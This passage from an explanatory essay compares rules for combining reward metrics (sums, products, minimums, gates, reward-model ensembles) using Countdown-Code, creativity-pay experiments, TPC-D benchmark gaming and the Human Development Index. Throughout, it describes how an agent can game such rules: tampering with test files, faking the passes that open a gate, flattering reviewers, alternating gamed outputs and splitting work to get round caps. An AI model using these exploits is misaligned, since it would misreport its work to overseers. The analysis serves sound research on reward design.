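Verma adds that such a gate works only if the agent already gets some answers at least partly right. If F1 is close to zero on nearly every attempt, the gate blocks the behavioural rewards and the agent learns nothing from them. In that case, he recommends starting with imitation, partial credit or easier questions.

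### Paying people for quantity times creativity

An experiment on pay produced the opposite result from Countdown-Code. Kachelmeier, Reichert and Williamson (2008), in *Measuring and Motivating Quantity, Creativity, or Both*, asked people to design rebus puzzles, which represent a phrase with words or pictures, such as "eggs" written above "easy" for "eggs over easy". Simon (2012) describes the four pay rules in *Need Creativity?*. One group received a fixed sum. The others earned money for the number of puzzles they made, for the puzzles' creativity, or for quantity weighted by creativity. Other people rated the puzzles afterwards.

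The group paid by creativity-weighted score, the product of quantity and creativity, had significantly lower creativity-weighted scores than the group paid for quantity alone. Both groups made about the same number of highly creative puzzles, but the group on creativity-weighted pay made significantly fewer puzzles overall.

Kachelmeier and colleagues explain that participants on weighted pay tended to submit only their more creative ideas, but couldn't produce more of them by focusing this way. Williamson told Simon that such people "start censoring themselves". The participants left out ordinary puzzles that would still have added to their score.

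This reduced participants' pay because the score was a product. A person who has 20 minutes and spends t minutes on each puzzle makes 20/t puzzles. If their average rating is c(t), their total score is 20c(t)/t. Doubling the time per puzzle halves the number of puzzles, so it raises the score only if it more than doubles the average rating. If extra time has little effect on creativity, the best plan under the product is to work fast, just as it is under quantity pay. The rule rewarded the right behaviour, but participants on weighted pay didn't realise they could earn more by working fast.

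*The Role of Incentives in Sustaining High-Creativity Production Over Time* (Kachelmeier, Wang and Williamson, 2014) shows the scale of the effect in a later experiment with a similar design. The researchers gave 79 business students 20 minutes to design puzzles. Panels of eight raters scored each puzzle from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest scores and averaged the rest. They told every participant that they valued puzzles rated 6 or more, a rating that about 15 per cent of puzzles had reached in earlier experiments.

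One group received $25 whatever they did. A second earned between $5 and $45, depending on the number of puzzles. The third was paid in much the same way, but only for puzzles rated 6 or more, so its pay worked like quantity multiplied by a pass-or-fail score.

| Pay rule | Participants | Puzzles each | Rated 6 or more | Rated 6 or more, ten days later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed | 26 | 13.5 | 2.7 | 0.69 |
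| Quantity | 27 | 24.2 | 2.4 | 1.44 |
| Only puzzles rated 6 or more | 26 | 14 | about 2.5 | 0.92 |

The pass mark removed the additional ordinary puzzles but added no good ones. To match the quantity group's total rating with 14 puzzles instead of 24, the pass-mark group would have needed an average rating about 1.7 times as high. If the quantity group averaged 4, for instance, the pass-mark group would have needed to average 6.9.

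The last column comes from a surprise request when participants returned for their money. The researchers offered everyone another $10 for one more puzzle, with the option of adding up to ten. The quantity group produced about twice as many highly creative puzzles as the fixed-pay group, which Kachelmeier and colleagues attribute to the quantity group's earlier practice. The pass-mark group fell in between, but its differences from the other two weren't statistically significant.

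Texas McCombs' *Creative Workers Need Both Incentives and Breaks*, an account of the version published in 2019, reports that a group paid under one rule of this kind produced significantly fewer highly creative ideas. The rule paid only for ideas above a minimum level of creativity.

### When participants choose their contract

Weighted pay might still help by attracting people who are good at the creative part, but in *Attracting Creativity* (Kachelmeier and Williamson, 2010) their advantage was short-lived. Participants chose between quantity pay and creativity-weighted pay before designing puzzles. Those who chose weighted pay thought of themselves as more creative, and their first puzzles got higher ratings. Over the whole session, though, the people on quantity pay overtook them on the creativity-weighted score. The same happened when Kachelmeier and Williamson assigned the contracts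 at random. Simon reports Williamson's explanation that people who already had one or two good ideas took this as a sign of their creativity, chose the weighted contract and then ran out of ideas.

A repetition of the choice experiment had the opposite result. In Deason's master's thesis, *Incentivizing Creativity* (2017), participants who chose weighted pay made as many puzzles as those who chose quantity pay. Their puzzles were rated higher, and more of them were highly creative. Deason had suspected that creative work under weighted pay exhausts a mental resource, but giving some participants glucose to restore it reduced their creative output. Because all participants chose their own contract, the better results may be due to the people who picked weighted pay, the pay itself, or both. The results still show that the 2010 finding isn't certain to recur, even with the same task.

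Knox (2020), in *Semantic Processing Theory Could Help Explain the Effectiveness of Creativity Incentives*, suggests why results differ between tasks. In his numerical model, workers choose between thinking narrowly and thinking more loosely and creatively. On a task that needs little creativity, workers paid for quantity think narrowly, so a creativity incentive can get them to think more loosely. On a very creative task, they have to think loosely under any contract, so the incentive doesn't change how they think. Designing puzzles may be such a task.

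### What separates the successes from the failure

The table compares the cases on the points that seem to matter. The multiplier is the factor meant to control how much the rest of the score counts.

| Case | Multiplier | Does gamed work score low on it? | Can the agent raise it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | Resemblance to demonstrations, by degree | Yes | Yes, by leaving the tests alone | Much better than adding |
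| Bug fixing | Resemblance to human fixes, by degree | Little gaming to detect | Yes, by making smaller edits | About the same as adding |
| Search agent | Correctness, by degree | Yes | To some extent | Probably better than adding |
| Puzzles, 2008 | Creativity, by degree | Little gaming to detect | Apparently not at will | Worse than quantity pay |
| Puzzles, 2014 | Creativity, as a pass mark | Little gaming to detect | Apparently not at will | Fewer puzzles, no more good ones |

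People paid for quantity did little gaming that the creativity rating could penalize. They could have handed in scribbles, but in 2014 they also made significantly more puzzles rated between 4 and 6 than the fixed-pay group, so not all of their extra output was worthless. Multiplying the two metrics reduced some of that output without preventing much gaming.

The rating would also have been a weak defence if people had tried to game it. On a scale from 1 to 10, the worst possible puzzle still earns a sixth as much as a puzzle rated 6, so anyone who could produce seven scribbles in the time it takes to make one such puzzle would score higher by doing so. A discriminator's score, by contrast, can fall close to zero. The count of puzzles also has no upper limit, whereas the verifier's mark in Countdown-Code can't exceed 1.

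Raising the multiplier was easy in Countdown-Code because the model only had to return a file unchanged, and it had already seen thousands of examples, most of them honest. It also received a score for every answer during training. The puzzle designers got their ratings only after they had finished, so they couldn't use them to learn which ideas the raters liked. An agent can't learn from an incentive on S what its feedback leaves out, but the incentive can still draw effort away from P. People with immediate ratings and more time might have learned to raise the product, as the model did.

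Replacing the degree of creativity with a pass mark didn't solve this problem. About 85 per cent of the puzzles, including those just below the mark, received no reward, and participants had no better idea how to reach it. A pass mark suits a multiplier such as "the test file is unchanged", which an honest agent can satisfy every time. When most honest work would fall short, a graded multiplier at least keeps some reward for ordinary work and small improvements.

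## What new exploits does each rule create?

The nonlinear rules reduce the reward for pushing one metric to extremes, but they let an agent exploit details that matter less in a sum, such as where a metric's zero is set. Most of these exploits can be fixed, but the fix usually requires extra measurement or discards information.

### Raising the lower metric cheaply

Under the minimum, the agent can increase its score only by raising the lower metric, so it looks for the easiest way to do that, honest or not. This did no harm in the original effort example because P was never the lower metric.

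A wrong scale changes that. Suppose the reviewer marks generously, so that S = 2q, while P is still q + 3g. An honest agent has P = 10 and S = 20, so it can give up some S at no cost. It games P until the two metrics meet:

10 + 2g = 20 − 2g, which gives g = 2.5

The score rises from 10 to 15 and the true value falls from 10 to 7.5. With S = 4q, the agent would spend 5 units on gaming.

A strict reviewer does no harm as long as nobody can game S. But suppose the reviewer halves every mark, and a unit of effort spent on flattery raises the mark as much as 1.2 units of honest work. With honest work alone, P = 10 and S = 5. Moving a unit of effort to flattery raises S by only 0.1, but the agent's score is the lower of P and S, so it gains by moving effort until P falls to the level of S, after about 4.5 units. Its score rises from 5 to 5.45, while the true value falls from 10 to 5.45.

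The designer can fix this by scoring work they know is honest and rescaling the metrics until their scores for it match. This requires trustworthy examples for each kind of task, because a scale that suits easy programs may not suit hard ones.

### One low reading decides the score

A competitor who can damage only one of a rival's metrics does the most harm under the minimum. Suppose an honest program deserves 10 on both metrics, but a hostile reviewer gives it 2 on one of them. The weighted sum, with each weight set to one half, falls from 10 to 6, the geometric mean to about 4.5 and the minimum to 2.

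Honest errors have the same effect, and they accumulate as the designer adds checks. If each check wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good programs, independently of the others, two checks together reject 9.75 per cent of them and ten reject about 40 per cent.

Taking the median of three independent readings would cut each check's error rate from 5 to about 0.7 per cent, but it triples the measurement required. Using the second-lowest metric instead of the lowest needs less measurement, but it lets the agent neglect one metric completely. With only two metrics, the second lowest is the maximum, so an agent could score well by gaming either one.

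### When one trick fools every judge

The minimum gives little protection if the same trick raises both metrics. Researchers have studied this problem with ensembles, which are groups of reward models that score the same response. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest of these scores as the training reward. The models are all meant to measure the same quality, so one low score suggests that the others may be wrong.

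Suppose five models score an honest answer 6, 6, 7, 6 and 5, and a gamed answer 9, 9, 8, 9 and 1. The gamed answer has the higher mean, 7.2 to 6, but the honest one has the higher minimum, 5 to 1. If the trick also works on the fifth model and raises its score to 9, the gamed answer has the higher minimum too, 8 to 5.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues compared taking the minimum of several reward models' scores with taking the mean, and with a rule that lowers the mean when the models disagree. They used a separate "gold" reward model as the standard of true quality and looked for overoptimisation, where the training reward keeps rising while the gold score falls.

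In best-of-k sampling, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation with the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but the mean led to overoptimisation when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Compared with single reward models, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Under PPO, the minimum reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

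Random label errors don't consistently favour one kind of response, so they are an easier test than a bias that every model learns. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models in an ensemble could make similar errors. A disagreement penalty doesn't help when the models agree on an error. Ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning.

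If a trick has a 10 per cent chance of fooling each of five models independently, it fools all five once in 100,000 attempts. If the models learned the same bias from the same data, it may fool all five 10 per cent of the time. WARM's later decline in Fu and colleagues' comparison suggests that averaging similar models has limits too.

Judges with different weaknesses should help more than extra copies of the same judge. Hidden tests and a human reviewer, for instance, probably share fewer errors than two reward models trained on the same preferences. But pretraining judges separately is expensive, and judges that differ more will also disagree more about honest work, which lowers its minimum score.

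### Negative scores and movable zeros

Reward models often produce negative scores, and multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. A response with P = −3 and S = −4 scores 12 under the product rule, while one with P = S = 3 scores 9. An agent with two negative metrics gains by making both worse. If only S is negative, every improvement in P lowers the score.

A designer can replace negative values with zero before multiplying, but then all responses with a negative metric tie, and the agent gets no credit for improving them until both metrics are positive. Exponentiating the metrics P and S instead makes both positive, but e^P × e^S equals e^(P+S), which ranks responses in the same order as P + S, so a high score on one metric can again make up for a low score on the other.

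Under the product rule, adding a constant to one metric can change the ranking. Suppose program A has P = 8 and S = 2, and program B has P = 4 and S = 5. B wins by 20 to 16. If the reviewer adds 10 marks to each program's S, A wins by 96 to 60. A weighted sum would keep the same ranking because both scores would rise by the same amount.

The next table gives the units of gaming in the effort example when the reviewer marks correctly, doubles every mark (an error of scale) or adds 10 to every mark (an error of zero point).

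| Rule | S = q | S = 2q | S = q + 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal-weight sum | 10 | any amount | 10 |
| Product | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.21 | 2.5 | 5.36 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2.5 | 3.33 |

Doubling S doubles every product, so the agent's best choice stays the same. Adding 10 marks to S triples the amount of gaming, because an agent that does no honest work still has S = 10, so its product no longer falls to zero. In the sum, doubling S doubles its weight relative to P, which here makes every division of effort score the same.

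Some designers set the zero from the results, giving the worst observed value 0 and the best 1. An entrant can exploit this by submitting a decoy. Suppose the reviewer's marks are 7 for program A, 9 for program B and 6 for a third program, so A has S = 1/3 and B has S = 1. If A has P = 10 and B has P = 4, B wins with a product of 4 to A's 3.3. If A's developer also enters a worthless program that gets a mark of 3, A's S rises to 2/3 and A wins by 6.7 to 4.

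Fixing the end points in advance prevents this, but some results may then fall outside the range. The Human Development Index has an income ceiling of $75,000 per head, which nine countries exceeded in 2023, according to UNDP's *Technical Notes*. Further income growth in those countries adds nothing to their scores.

### How precomputed answers inflated a database benchmark

Products and geometric means treat equal percentage changes alike, whatever their absolute size, so an agent can greatly raise its score by changing one component by a huge factor. Database vendors did this in the 1990s on TPC-D, an industry benchmark from the Transaction Processing Performance Council.

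The TPC-D benchmark timed 17 complex queries and two functions that inserted and deleted data. Its "power" metric was the geometric mean of these times, inverted to give a rate per hour. A single time close to zero would pull the whole mean towards zero, so the designers did not allow any reported query time to be less than a thousandth of the longest.

*Issues in Benchmark Metric Selection* (Crolotte, 2009) describes how vendors soon noticed that they gained most by speeding up the short queries. One technique was to compute parts of the answers in advance. The benchmark partly protected against this by requiring its two update functions to update any stored results as well. Large tables stored already joined together therefore took a lot of work to update, but a summary table was small enough to update with almost none. One query normally scanned a table of about 600 million rows. With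 a summary of a few thousand rows, its time fell from minutes to less than a second.

Suppose each of the 19 operations takes 100 seconds and the vendor cuts one query to 0.2 seconds. In Crolotte's calculation, the arithmetic mean falls 5 per cent, to 95 seconds, while the geometric mean falls 28 per cent, to 72. If the vendor cut ten queries to 0.2 seconds, the arithmetic mean would fall to about 47 seconds and the geometric mean to 3.8. The resulting rate would roughly double under the arithmetic mean and rise 26-fold under the geometric mean.

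A single cut has a larger effect when there are only two components. If one time falls from 100 to 0.2 seconds and the other stays at 100, the arithmetic mean falls to about 50 and the geometric mean to about 4.5. The floor doesn't prevent this because it allows times as low as 0.1 seconds.

The results differ because only one of the rules has a ceiling. The faster component's speed has risen 500-fold, which raises the geometric mean of the two speeds by a factor of √500, or about 22. Inverting the arithmetic mean of the times gives the harmonic mean of the speeds, which can't exceed twice the lower speed. So the arithmetic mean that Crolotte recommends for times acts as a nonlinear rule with a ceiling when the designer scores speed.

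Crolotte also considered adding a small constant to every time before taking the geometric mean, then subtracting it from the result. With a constant of 0.01 seconds, the two-component mean is still only about 4.6. With a constant of 10 seconds it is about 23.5, and larger constants bring it closer to the arithmetic mean. The TPC had rejected this remedy because the formula would use times that nobody had measured.

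*TPC Benchmark Status March, 1999* (Shanley, 1999) reported that several query times had fallen almost to zero by early 1999. Whether this was gaming depended on what the benchmark was supposed to measure. The TPC's members agreed that stored summaries helped customers who run the same reports repeatedly. But TPC-D was meant to represent questions that nobody could anticipate, and the stored summaries moved much of the work into the database load.

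The TPC replaced TPC-D that spring with two benchmarks. TPC-R, for routine reports, allowed vendors to compute answers in advance, while TPC-H, for unpredictable questions, banned the practice (Shanley, *TPC Benchmark Status May, 1999*). TPC-H kept the old power metric as half of its overall score. Even so, the inflation didn't return, according to Crolotte's slides on the episode, *Issues in Metric Selection*. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, still describe the power test as a geometric mean of running times.

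TPC-H's ban on stored summaries stopped this exploit without a change of formula. An arithmetic mean would also have rewarded stored summaries, though much less. Because of the ban, TPC-H gives no credit for a technique that many customers find useful.

The designers of a later benchmark, TPC-DS, changed the formula. In *The Making of TPC-DS*, Nambiar and Poess object that the power metric treats cutting a query from 6 hours to 2 the same as cutting one from 6 seconds to 2. Their 2006 design added up the total time, so the first change saves four hours and the second saves four seconds. It also allowed stored summaries for part of the data but penalised their use by adding a fraction of the loading time to the total. With seven simultaneous streams of queries, that fraction was 7 per cent. Nambiar and Poess acknowledge that the size of such a penalty may seem arbitrary.

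### The Human Development Index near zero

The Human Development Index is similarly sensitive at the bottom of its income scale. Zimbabwe's income in 2010 was so close to the scale's minimum that another $10 per head would have raised its income score from about 0.012 to 0.020 and its overall score by about a fifth.

*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculated how much extra income would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. It was $0.51 per person a year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The richest country's figure was over 17,000 times the poorest's, although its income was only 460 times as high. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by $0.52 per person and shortened life expectancy by a year would have increased the country's index score.

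Ravallion calculates in *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?* that, to leave last place by matching the Democratic Republic of Congo, Zimbabwe would have needed to raise either its combined measure of schooling from 8.2 to 41 years or its income to $240 per head. The index therefore gave the government a strong incentive to focus on income. Ravallion criticised this incentive but did not accuse any government of gaming the index.

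The geometric mean and the choice of zero both contributed to this effect. Ravallion found that changing the formula lowered the implied value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. Different end points would have made the effect smaller. For example, setting the zero at $100 instead of $163 would have raised Zimbabwe's index from 0.14 to about 0.27.

Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, replied on behalf of the office that produces the index. He argued that the index measures people's capabilities, meaning their opportunities to lead worthwhile lives, and doesn't put a price on life. On this view, the large differences in the trade-off arise because extra income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries. He also calculated that the new formula lowered Africa's average only from 64.1 to 62.3 per cent of the world average.

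In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez defended giving more weight to whichever dimension is furthest behind, arguing, for instance, that a country should put more emphasis on health after an HIV epidemic. This is a good reason to limit how far a high score on one metric can make up for a low score on another, but it doesn't justify a zero point at which $10 a year changes the index by a fifth.

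Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that imperfect substitution doesn't require such trade-offs. He proposed the Chakravarty index, a saturating sum that gives diminishing credit to each component before adding them. The credit for a year of life then doesn't depend on a country's income. But *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the Chakravarty indices have more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but less sensible rankings.

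Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, defends the geometric form against Anand's criticism. He argues that an extra year of life is worth more to a person who can live it in better conditions, and that a separate calculation combining the countries can still give priority to saving lives in poor ones. He thinks readers mistake the list of national scores for this calculation, which the Human Development Report doesn't provide.

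Fleurbaey accepts that results near the zero point depend heavily on where the designer sets it. He recommends either having a strong argument for the chosen zero or checking whether other choices change the conclusions. Under the geometric mean, zero should mark conditions so bad that success on other measures no longer matters. For schooling, he suggests that this point lies below zero years, because children also learn from their families.

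He also shows that the geometric mean is unusually volatile near zero. If the other two components are 0.5, the marginal return to the third component stays below 3 until its score drops below 0.02. Zimbabwe's income score was below 0.02, and its marginal return was about 4. Under the minimum, the marginal return never exceeds 1, so a small change near zero can't have such a large effect.

### Faking the metric that opens the gate

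A gate makes some rewards depend on one metric, which raises the reward for faking that metric. Suppose a coding agent can earn 1 point for passing the tests and 1 point each for layout, brevity and comments, which are easy to get. Under a plain sum, it collects the three easy points whether or not it passes the tests, so a faked pass adds 1 point. If it gets those three points only when the tests pass, a faked pass adds 4. An agent that loses the equivalent of 2 points by faking the tests would therefore fake them only under the gate.

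The gate raises the reward for passing honestly and for passing by cheating by the same amount, so the agent will choose whichever is easier. In Li and colleagues' maths experiments, the gate worked well with correctness as a reliable primary metric. In Countdown-Code, the model could edit the test file, so a gate that relied on that file would also have accepted answers that passed only because the model had tampered with the tests.

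The designer should therefore use the metric that is hardest to fake as the gate and check some of the passes independently. In this example, if a detected fake scores zero, faking stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds one half. If the agent also loses 4 points when caught, the threshold falls to one quarter. A second, independent gate would make faking harder, but if each gate accepts 90 per cent of honest work, only 81 per cent passes both.

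The TPC uses human checks of this kind. Independent auditors verify every result before publication, and member companies then have 60 days to challenge it (Nambiar and Poess, 2009, *Performance Evaluation and Benchmarking*). Such checks are practical for a small number of benchmark results, but would be expensive for the millions of answers a language model may write during training.

### Combining the metrics before or after averaging

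As the pass-or-fail example showed, a nonlinear rule can give different totals for single outputs and for averages. When half of an agent's outputs pass only the primary test and half pass only the secondary one, the average product is 0 but the product of the averages is 0.25. The difference is the covariance, a measure of whether the two metrics tend to be high on the same outputs:

average of P × S = (average P) × (average S) + covariance

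Here the covariance is −0.25. If half the outputs scored 1 on both metrics and the rest scored 0 on both, the averages would be the same, but the covariance would be +0.25 and the average product would be 0.5. Multiplying the averages therefore can't distinguish an agent that sometimes does well on both metrics in the same output from one that never does.

If a rule averages each metric across programs and then takes the minimum, an agent can raise its score by faking the tests in half of its programs and flattering the reviewer in the rest. If each gamed program scores 30 on one metric and 0 on the other, the minimum of the averages is 15, compared with 10 for honest work.

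The same limitation affects the Human Development Index, which averages income, schooling and life expectancy across a population before combining them. Fleurbaey points out that the index therefore does not show whether the same people are poor, badly educated and short-lived. Calculating a score for each person would show this, but it would require all three measurements for the same individuals.

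Applying the minimum to each output prevents alternation but makes measurement errors lower the score more. In the earlier example, where noise turned each honest 10 into 5 or 15, the minimum averaged 7.5. Averaging four readings of each metric before taking the minimum raises this to about 8.6 but takes four times as many measurements. Averaging each metric across many programs first would bring the score close to 10, but would let the agent alternate again.

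An agent can still game a capped metric up to the cap. If each output is scored separately, it can also get around a cap or saturating function by splitting one piece of work into several smaller ones. With a cap of 10 points per output, a program worth 30 earns 10 points, while three programs worth 10 each earn 30 in total. Under the saturating function 40P/(P + 10), where P is what a program is worth, the single program earns 30 points and the three smaller ones earn 60 in total.

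Applying the cap to the agent's total output removes the gain from splitting work, but it also removes the reward for further honest work once the agent reaches the cap. In language-model training, the number of answers per prompt is usually fixed, so the model can't split its work across more answers. It may be able to split its work across steps if the designer rewards each step of a long task separately and lets the model decide how many steps to take.
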